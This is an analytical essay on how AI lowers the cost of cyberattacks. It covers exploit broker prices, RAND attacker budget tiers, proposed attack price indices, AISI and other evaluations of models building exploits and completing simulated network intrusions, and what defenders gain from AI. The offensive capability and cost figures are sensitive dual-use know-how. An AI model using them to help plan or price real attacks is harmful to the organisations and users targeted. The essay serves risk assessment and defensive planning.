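Pesoli and colleagues show how much work it takes to turn a suspected flaw into a product for sale. Claude Opus 4.6 generated 112 reports about Firefox, but only 22 led to accepted vulnerabilities. The same model built two crude Firefox exploits, with some of the browser's protections missing, for about $2,000 each, including failed attempts. Crowdfense has offered up to $3.5 million for exploits against Apple's Safari browser. That difference reflects the steps missing from the crude exploits, as well as reliability, secrecy and scarcity, so we can infer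 little from it about discovery alone.

Their paper, which uses "bugonomics" to mean the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws, makes the same distinction between production cost and price. Price also depends on the exploit's usefulness to the buyer, its scarcity and exclusivity, the legal risk, and the alternatives available. They expect a separation rather than "a single price collapse", in which weak reports become cheap, well-documented reports that help makers fix flaws become more valuable, and complete exploit chains remain a distinct product. This is more a judgement than a result, because the paper's equations add up the costs of finding and fixing flaws and, as they say, do not model supply and demand.

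Two of the three authors work at Bynario, the start-up that reached Apple's limit on bug reports after using AI to find macOS flaws. The third works at Vanta, which sells security compliance software. Both companies could benefit if customers spend more on confirming and fixing flaws, the work that the authors expect to become scarce.

Ellis describes a market that is splitting in two, with firms in the middle disappearing. A few government customers pay millions for complete exploit chains with maintenance, while many smaller customers, such as local police forces, buy simple tools for unlocking phones. According to Ellis, filings in a lawsuit between WhatsApp and NSO Group show customers paying from $3 million to more than $70 million. At the cheaper end, the phone-unlocking company Cellebrite increased its revenue by 23% to $401 million in 2024, and in January 2026 it launched a service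 that charges per device.

That is good evidence that there are two kinds of customer, but not that AI caused the split. The split was visible before AI could find many flaws, and unlocking a phone is cheap mainly because the cost of one exploit is spread over thousands of devices. Ellis expects AI to widen the split by exposing makers that are slow to patch, while companies such as Apple and Google use it to rebuild their defences.

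Ellis also has an interest in the subject, as the founder of Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company that depends on makers paying outsiders to find flaws in their products. None of these authors would gain from saying that skilled bug-hunting has lost its value.

The argument that building chains is the scarce part of the work may already be out of date. Ellis wrote in April 2026 and Pesoli and colleagues in May, before The Hacker News reported in October that XBOW had built a three-flaw Chrome chain in six days with a publicly available model. If other teams can repeat that, the later stages of the work are getting cheaper too, and the best remaining reasons for high prices would be upkeep, secrecy and the shortage of sellers whom governments trust.

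### What the price lists show

Crowdfense's price list is the easiest to follow over time. Its top iPhone and Android offers were the same in 2026, when ForkLog checked them, as in 2024. Its highest offer in 2024 was $9 million, for a chain of phone exploits that arrives by text message and needs no click, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*.

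The list shows no fall in the top prices, but it is weak evidence that they have stayed stable, because they date from 2024. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, which surveyed price lists in early 2026, labels Crowdfense's as its 2024 programme. AISLE's latest figure, a $9 million offer, also can't show how the market reacted to Mythos Preview, because the offer was made about two years earlier.

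SC Magazine's *crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* reports up to $3 million for Chrome exploits in 2024, while TrendAI's survey found $1.5 million for a full chain through desktop Chrome. Both figures describe the same programme, so they most likely refer to different products and probably don't show a fall in price. The $250,000 figure for XBOW's chain is lower still, but nobody reported a sale.

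*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* reports that Operation Zero cut its $20 million offer to $2.5 million in August 2025. But the sourcing is doubtful, and Ellis says the $20 million offer lasted through 2025. Even if the cut was real, it came before the models that made large-scale vulnerability discovery cheap.

Brokers sometimes lower their listed prices when supply grows. Some years ago, Zerodium cut its offer for a one-click iPhone exploit chain from $1.5 million to $1 million, saying that too many researchers were working on such exploits. AI could lower prices in the same way. But brokers have little reason to advertise a cut, and SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero's chief executive has claimed that rivals leave their public price lists out of date.

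Even someone who knows an exploit's agreed price can miss a fall in what the researcher expects to earn. The broker Maor Shwartz described paying researchers part of the price once the buyer had tested the exploit and the rest over three to six months. Suppose a $600,000 exploit earns six monthly payments of $100,000, starting on delivery and stopping if the maker fixes the flaw. With a 10% monthly chance of a fix, the researcher can expect about $469,000. If that chance rises to 50%, the expected total falls to about $197,000, although the price in the contract is still $600,000.

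Prices from actual sales would be better evidence, but the public record of them is years behind. The latest sales described above, Peter Williams's to Operation Zero, took place between 2022 and 2025 and involved stolen exploits.

### The bottom of the market

Some sellers on criminal forums advertise exploits at very low prices. In April 2026, according to Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026), a seller asked $17,000 for exclusive rights to what was supposedly a complete zero-day chain for the latest iPhones, and as little as $900 for a non-exclusive copy. Crowdfense's lowest offer for a zero-click iPhone chain is almost 300 times the exclusive price. The advertisement is much more likely to be false than to show that iPhone exploits have lost over 99% of their value.

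BI.ZONE's study of zero-day advertisements in 2026 doesn't settle the question. Its published breakdown covers products and types of flaw. According to Antipov, sellers claimed that the exploit worked on current versions in only a quarter of the advertisements, so a low price may reflect an outdated exploit. Some deals closed within six hours, as we would expect from d'Antoine's argument if buyers and sellers feared that the flaw would soon be fixed, but an honest seller with a good product might also find a buyer that fast.

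TrendAI found the criminal exploit trade shrinking in 2021, but its later study, covering January 2023 to January 2026, found that the trade had revived and that buyers still wanted exploits for known flaws (n-days). Attackers can also buy ready-made access to company networks instead of exploits. Prices for that access appeared to rise sharply in late 2025, but much of the increase came from Rapid7 changing which forums it studied. The later TrendAI study and Rapid7's study both end before the spring of 2026, when Mythos Preview showed how cheaply AI could build exploits for known flaws.

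Prices seem most likely to fall first for n-day exploits of the kind that Mythos Preview built for about $2,000. The highest asking price for such an exploit in Pavlovskaia and Belousov's data is $10,000, which a criminal with access to an equally capable model would have little reason to pay.

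## Does a fixed budget keep describing the same attacker?

A fixed budget describes a more capable attacker each time attack tasks get cheaper. RAND has kept the same attacker budgets since 2024, although AI has made some of the tasks those budgets cover far cheaper. Researchers have proposed ways to track this change, but the closest existing measurements count hours of expert work or successful exploits, and none gives the cost of a whole attack.

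### Fixed budget or fixed capability

Suppose that in 2024 a customer required a system to withstand an attacker with $1 million, and that AI has since cut the cost of attacks to a fifth. The same $1 million now pays for an attack that would have cost $5 million in 2024. If the customer keeps the figure at $1 million, the system has to stop those larger attacks. To require protection against only the same attacks as before, the customer would lower the figure to $200,000.

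Let W be the work an attack needs, measured by what it would have cost in 2024, and let P be the current price of that work relative to 2024. The cost to compromise is then C = PW. For an attack to cost more than a fixed budget B, W must be greater than B/P, which grows as P falls. If the attacker's capability is fixed instead, at the work B would have bought in 2024, W only has to stay above B, and the attacker's budget is PB, which shrinks as P falls.

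Under a fixed budget, the defender in this example has to make attacks take five times as much work to keep meeting the same requirement. Blaze and colleagues chose this approach for ciphers, where 14 extra key bits offset 20 years of cheaper chips with almost no added burden. A company has no equivalent setting and might have to isolate systems, replace software or vet its staff more carefully.

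A defender who plans for a fixed capability can leave the system alone, but more attackers will be able to break in as the attack gets cheaper. If 20 groups in the world can spend $1 million on an attack and 200 can spend $200,000, a price drop from $1 million to $200,000 raises the number of groups that can afford the attack from 20 to 200.

Whether the budget should stay fixed depends on why the customer picked the sum. If $1 million was an estimate of what criminal groups can spend, it should stay, because the groups still have the money. If it was shorthand for a skilled team working for a few months, it should fall with the cost of that capability. In a long contract, keeping the budget fixed means the supplier has to pay for stronger defences as attack tools improve. If the capability is fixed instead, the customer bears that risk and ends up with a system that more people can break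 into.

RAND's definitions combine a budget with a skill level. An OC3 operation is comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. The definition doesn't specify whether those professionals use current AI models. If they do, OC3 becomes more capable with every new model. If they don't, $1 million now buys more than the ten professionals could do, so the budget and the team describe different attackers. Only OC5's skill level is designed to change over time, since its staff have expertise "years ahead of the (public) state of the art".

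### The three routes at lower prices

In the earlier example of a company with three possible attack routes, cheaper tasks lower the total cost of some routes more than others. Route A combined a $500,000 exploit chain with $150,000 of labour. Route B used $10,000 of purchased access, a $100,000 exploit and the same labour. Route C was a $300,000 bribe. The table gives the cost of one attempt.

| Change in prices | Route A | Route B | Route C | Cheapest |
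|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $650,000 | $260,000 | $300,000 | $260,000 |
| Exploits cost 99% less | $155,000 | $161,000 | $300,000 | $155,000 |
| Labour also costs 90% less | $20,000 | $26,000 | $300,000 | $20,000 |

If the price of exploits falls by 99%, Route A becomes the cheapest route, but the total falls by only 40%. Even if exploits were free, labour would still cost $150,000. When labour also becomes cheaper, the total falls by a further 87%.

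A company that had to withstand an attacker with $200,000 would pass at the original prices and fail after the first change. If the attacker had $100,000, the company would fail only after the second change. The total cost of the attack falls from $260,000 to $20,000, but it stays between RAND's $10,000 limit for OC2 and its $1 million limit for OC3. An OC3 attacker can still try more often, because a budget of $1 million pays for three attempts at the original prices, six after the first change and 50 after the second.

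The labour also falls to a tenth, from three people working for three months to one person working for about four weeks, which is roughly what RAND allows an OC2 operation. If that person works without pay, the only expense is $5,000 for the exploits, which is also within OC2's budget. A lone professional could then carry out an attack that previously took a criminal syndicate.

The first change is probably too large. The biggest measured savings are in finding flaws, but the price of an exploit chain also covers turning flaws into reliable exploits and keeping them working. Suppose finding flaws makes up 30% of each exploit's price. If only that part falls by 99%, Route A costs $501,500 and Route B costs $230,300, so the total falls by just 11%. An attacker who buys exploits may save nothing, since brokers' listed offers have not come down.

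Some evidence suggests that AI can make an attacker's labour cheaper. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests on the simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. It also became the first model to finish the institute's other simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the networks had no defenders, and the attacker started with access in both tests. A 90% saving is therefore more plausible for exploring a network than for staying hidden in one.

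### What recent frameworks did with the 2024 budgets

RAND's own research shows that attackers at the bottom of its scale can now do much more. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier RAND study in which people tried to solve hacking exercises with the help of chatbots from August 2025. Participants had eight hours and almost never solved the harder exercises. In 2026 the researchers gave the same exercises to Claude Code, an AI agent that anyone can install, with instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

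OC1's $1,000 budget would now pay for the full set of exercises 50 times, and the attacker would need none of the expertise that the definition assumes. But Sperisen and colleagues point out that the exercises had no defenders trying to detect the attack, and AI may be helping defenders too.

Their paper appeared in June 2026. In July, a report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the 2024 budgets without adjusting them for AI. The experts who rated which attacks each category could carry out had met in May 2025, before any of the models that Sperisen and colleagues tested came out. The report discusses AI as a target for theft and as a possible source of leaks, for instance when a coding assistant reveals restricted information to an employee. It also repeats the 2024 report's price range for zero-days, $10,000 to $2.5 million, although Crowdfense now offers at least $5 million for the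 most expensive chains.

In one change against the trend, RAND's 2026 list of attacks omits the separate entry for "direct access to zero-days at scale" that its 2024 list had. In May 2026 TrendAI found more than 300 critical zero-days in WordPress plugins for about $6,000, so an attacker no longer needs to be a state to get zero-days on that scale, at least in weaker software.

The unchanged sums may matter less than they seem to. RAND bases its recommended defences on experts' ratings, so out-of-date ratings would do more harm. RAND warned in 2024 that its scores described "current feasibility" and that some might change substantially. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that their assessments "will need to be revisited", but set no date. They list "shelf life" among the properties of an AI technique worth protecting. It would also help to estimate how long the attacker's budget will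 stay accurate.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) returns to naming attackers by type. It proposes facilities that meet Security Level 5 to protect AI models from "the most-advanced nation-state adversaries".

Other recent frameworks have also kept their tiers fixed. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, rates attackers on six scales, including a money scale with boundaries at $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million. Zhang derived these boundaries from what past attackers had spent, mostly on terrorism, and checked them against current prices for AI computing, hacking tools and laboratory equipment. On this scale, the falling prices in the three-route example do cross a boundary, because $20,000 is in a lower tier than $260,000.

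Zhang converted past spending to 2026 dollars, but that adjusts only for the prices of ordinary goods. A plot that cost $40,000 in 2009 therefore sits close on the scale to one that costs $40,000 today, even if the money now buys far more hacking. Using separate scales does show when a group ranks high on skill and low on money, which a single ladder like RAND's would hide.

Zhang also reviewed the safety policies of 12 AI developers. Only one of the attacker descriptions includes a sum of money. Magic, an AI coding company, imagined a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and "$1m in compute". Google DeepMind's policy refers to RAND's OC3, while others leave terms such as "well-resourced" undefined.

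*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) keeps the same attacker tiers but changes how often attackers in them succeed. For each tier, it multiplies the number of attacks by their success rate with AI and the harm each attack does. It assumes that AI adds little at the top two tiers, where operations depend on rare access and long-term stealth. It estimates the additional harm from GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, at about $56 billion.

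This approach avoids choosing between a fixed budget and fixed capability, but it requires a reliable success rate. The paper assigned the third tier a rate of 20% because GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts. AISI has since reported three of ten. Using that figure would increase the estimated harm from the third tier by half because of one more success against a network with no defenders.

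### An attack price index

Economists measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods every month. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar method with an evolving "basket of cyber goods". The researchers, at Google DeepMind, drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks, chose seven typical kinds of attack, and looked for the stages in each that cost attackers the most. They then wrote 50 test challenges covering those stages.

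With an index, a defender could choose either kind of requirement. If the index fell from 100 to 20, the defender could lower the assumed attacker budget from $1 million to $200,000, or keep it at $1 million and prepare for attackers five times as capable. But an index based on a fixed basket has several of the problems of consumer price indices, as well as some of its own.

Attackers switch to whatever has become cheap. Suppose an index tracks the cost of the inputs for Route B, initially the cheapest route. The index falls from 100 to 62 after the first price change and to 10 after the second. But Route A is now cheaper, and attackers who switch to it see their costs fall to 60 and then to 7.7. A defender who relied on the index would prepare for attackers 10 times as capable as before, when they are actually 13 times as capable.

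New kinds of attack have no earlier price to compare against. Before 2026, for example, nobody could have priced the attack that broke HAWK. Statisticians handle new consumer goods by pricing the old and new baskets in the same month and joining the two series. An attack index could do the same, but it would miss an attack's change from impossible to cheap, the change defenders most need to know about.

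Software makers also patch the flaws that attackers exploit. A browser flaw might cost $40,000 to exploit in January and, with AI, only $400 by December. But if the maker has patched it by then, the cheapest remaining flaw might cost $60,000. An index that keeps using the January version of the browser would fall by 99%, which shows how much attackers' tools have improved. An index of what it costs to attack users who have updated has to use the current version, and it would rise by 50%.

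A test set can also become too easy. AISI's main set of hacking tasks is the nearest thing to a regular index, although it measures the length of tasks instead of their price. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it put the figure at 4.7 months. Then Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI can't use this set to tell whether the model could complete even longer tasks.

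AISI gives each model the same budget of 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that models process and companies charge for. A low limit makes models easier to compare but hides what a richer attacker could do. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the length of tasks the best models could handle from about two hours to 14. With the higher limit, this length also appeared to double every 40 to 50 days instead of every 67 to 91.

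An index that recorded the cost per success, including the cost of failed attempts, would avoid having to choose a budget limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* recommends this measure, which the security company Irregular proposed. The cost per success is high when the budget for each attempt is very small, because almost every attempt fails, and when it is very large, because money is spent on attempts that have already gone wrong. A sensible attacker would pay the lowest cost between these extremes. These tests are affordable, since an average run with 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10, but reliable results need many tasks and repeated runs.

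*DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) reports the number of successful exploits per $1,000 on 869 flaws from ExploitGym, which is close to a price on a fixed set of tasks. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| System | Flaws exploited | Average cost per flaw attempted | Cost per successful exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoGNAVY-Exploit with GLM-5.2 | 79 | $4.80 | $53 |
| DoGNAVY-Exploit with GLM-5.3 | 157 | $20.91 | $116 |
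| GPT-5.5 | 129 | $35.43 | $239 |

The older model, GLM-5.2, looks best by this measure, although it exploited only half as many flaws as its successor. An attacker who needs to exploit one particular flaw can't substitute an easier one. An index therefore has to price each task separately, using the cheapest system that can do it, and record which tasks no system can do at any price.

Rodriguez and colleagues counted attackers' costs in time, effort, knowledge and the difficulty of repeating an attack on a larger scale. Time and effort convert fairly easily into money, but someone would have to put a price on a year of specialist training before an index could include it. Their published results are success rates. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model they tested, solved 12 of the 50 challenges and none of the 12 hardest.

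### Repricing, expiry dates and labour time

A company that doesn't want to wait for an index can measure its own cost to compromise by hiring a red team at regular intervals. If one team copied the customer database for $120,000 last year and another does it for $60,000 this year, the upper bound on that cost has halved. The teams should be similarly skilled, and the second should not have seen the first's findings. Otherwise, the lower price may reflect the second team's greater skill or prior knowledge of the network.

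AI agents make this harder to ensure. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that another had left on a test system, which saved it time and money. The company therefore has to clean up thoroughly between tests. It also has to let the second team use the AI models that real attackers would have.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend red-team exercises at level 4 of their scale to test the barriers between groups of employees who handle different secrets. If the red team also recorded its hours and spending, the exercises would measure the price of an attack at little extra cost.

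An expiry date is simpler and requires only agreement on how much error to tolerate. RAND's ceilings for OC3 and OC4 differ by a factor of ten, so the budgets have clearly expired once attacks that used to cost $10 million cost $1 million. That would take one generation of models if costs fall tenfold per generation, as CERT-EU estimated for analysing software, but more than nine if they fall 22% per generation, as Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured for smart contracts. The cost of a whole operation would probably fall more slowly than either rate, because AI does not make bribes or trusted agents cheaper.

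With so much disagreement about the rate, it may be better to tie a budget's expiry to an event than to a date. A requirement's budget could lapse, for example, when a publicly available model completes a named test at least half the time. Someone would have to keep the test running and make it harder when models can pass it reliably. AISI is already developing new simulations, including some with active defenders.

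A requirement can also specify resources other than money. RAND lists people and time beside each budget. Meta's safety policy, as Zhang quotes it, refers to work that would take "human expert teams one month or more". If the experts work without AI, this describes a fixed capability, because the amount they can do in a month doesn't change when models improve. But measuring how long a task takes requires people to do it. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, and it had few timings for the longest tasks.

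Tasks that take people equally long can also cost very different amounts to do with AI. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. Two attacks that would each take an expert 100 hours might cost $50 and $15,000 with AI, so a limit of 100 hours would treat them as equally difficult even though almost anyone could afford the $50 attack.

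Computing power is easier to count, but a fixed amount of it doesn't keep an attacker's capability fixed. AISI found that the average number of steps models completed on the 32-step network with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 in August 2024 to 9.8 in February 2026. Magic's attacker with $1 million of computing power therefore becomes more dangerous as models improve, just like one with $1 million in cash. Stating the budget in computing power does at least show that the attacker is assumed to have AI.

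### When attackers have different models

Even an accurate index would give different prices for different attackers. Because Mythos Preview is not public, some attackers have to use weaker models. In the three-route example, suppose three attackers are active in the same month. A government with access to the best models gets the full savings and pays $20,000. A criminal group with a weaker model saves 90% on exploits and 50% on labour, so its cheapest option is Route B, at $95,000. An attacker who uses no AI still pays $260,000.

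How long such differences last depends mainly on open-weight models. Zhang cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that these models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. On hacking tasks, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimates that GLM-5, an open-weight model, is 5.7 months behind. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, describes the gap on such tasks as "real but narrowing".

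A lag of a few months can still be a large gap in ability. If the length of tasks that the best models can complete doubles every 40 to 50 days, a model 5.7 months behind can complete tasks only about a twentieth to a tenth as long. If it doubles every 67 to 91 days, the lagging model can complete tasks about a sixth to a quarter as long.

For exploiting known flaws, the gap may already have closed. In *DoGNAVY-Exploit*, the open-weight GLM-5.3 exploited more flaws than GPT-5.5 at about half the cost per exploit. It exploited 157, as many as Mythos Preview did on a slightly larger version of the same test, and it came out only four months after Mythos Preview. The two tests may have used different settings, and DoGNAVY-Exploit runs several agents in parallel, so the result is partly due to the software around the model. But an attacker can use such software too. Keeping one model private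 doesn't keep prices high for long if a cheaper model with better software can do the same work.

If a requirement covers any attacker with a given budget, the relevant price is the lowest that any of them pays. A defender who cares only about criminals could use the price for attackers using open-weight models, provided no criminal has stolen or misused access to a better one. Because open-weight models lag behind restricted ones, a red team with access to a restricted model can measure today roughly what criminals will pay in six months, which gives the company time to respond.

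### When defenders use the same models

AI can also raise the cost to compromise by helping software makers fix flaws first. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites Anthropic's report that large technology companies with access to the Mythos model found zero-days five to ten times as fast as before. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities within a month of the model's release.

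*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that better tools don't help both sides equally, because an attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed. Suppose a program has ten exploitable flaws, and each side independently has the same chance, p, of finding each one. If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the probability that the attacker finds at least one the defender missed is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰.

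| Chance of finding each flaw | Attacker has a usable flaw if users install every fix | Attacker has a usable flaw if users install no fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 65% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 61% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 9% | Almost 100% |

Better tools help the attacker at first, because attacker and defender find different flaws. Once the tools find nearly every flaw, they help the defender. An organisation that doesn't install the fixes never gets that benefit, and each improvement in the tools leaves it worse off.

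The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that FIRST, an international association of security teams, now expects about 66,000 disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026, or 181 a day, after disclosures ran 46% above its February forecast. Some of these are old flaws that have only now received an official identifier. Even so, the center concludes that vulnerabilities are arriving faster than organisations can check and fix them.

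Faster fixes would leave the attacker's other savings in place. In the three-route example, suppose makers fix so many flaws that exploits return to their original prices, while labour stays 90% cheaper. Route A costs $515,000 and Route B $125,000, so the cost to compromise is still less than half the original $260,000. To restore the original cost, the company would also have to make the rest of the attack more expensive, for example by detecting intruders sooner.

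*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares how well AI agents attack and defend for a given amount of money. On the attack tasks, success kept rising as agents spent more. On the defence tasks, which involved investigating records of a simulated intrusion, the strongest models had nearly reached their best result after about 20 actions. A defender with little money can therefore get most of the benefit of using AI, but only the attacker gains much by spending more. The defence tasks did not test whether agents could prevent a break-in.

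*Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) argues for judging decoy systems directly by the costs they impose on attackers. The decoys it describes remember what each intruder has done, so someone who plants a tool and returns days later finds it still there. A convincing decoy keeps the intruder busy on a machine that holds nothing of value. If an AI agent spends $20 exploring each machine, and ten of the 11 machines it can reach are decoys, it will spend $120 on average to find the real one.

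Cheaper labour also weakens this defence. Decoys that doubled the labour in Routes A and B would once have added $150,000 to the cost of each, but with labour 90% cheaper they add $15,000.
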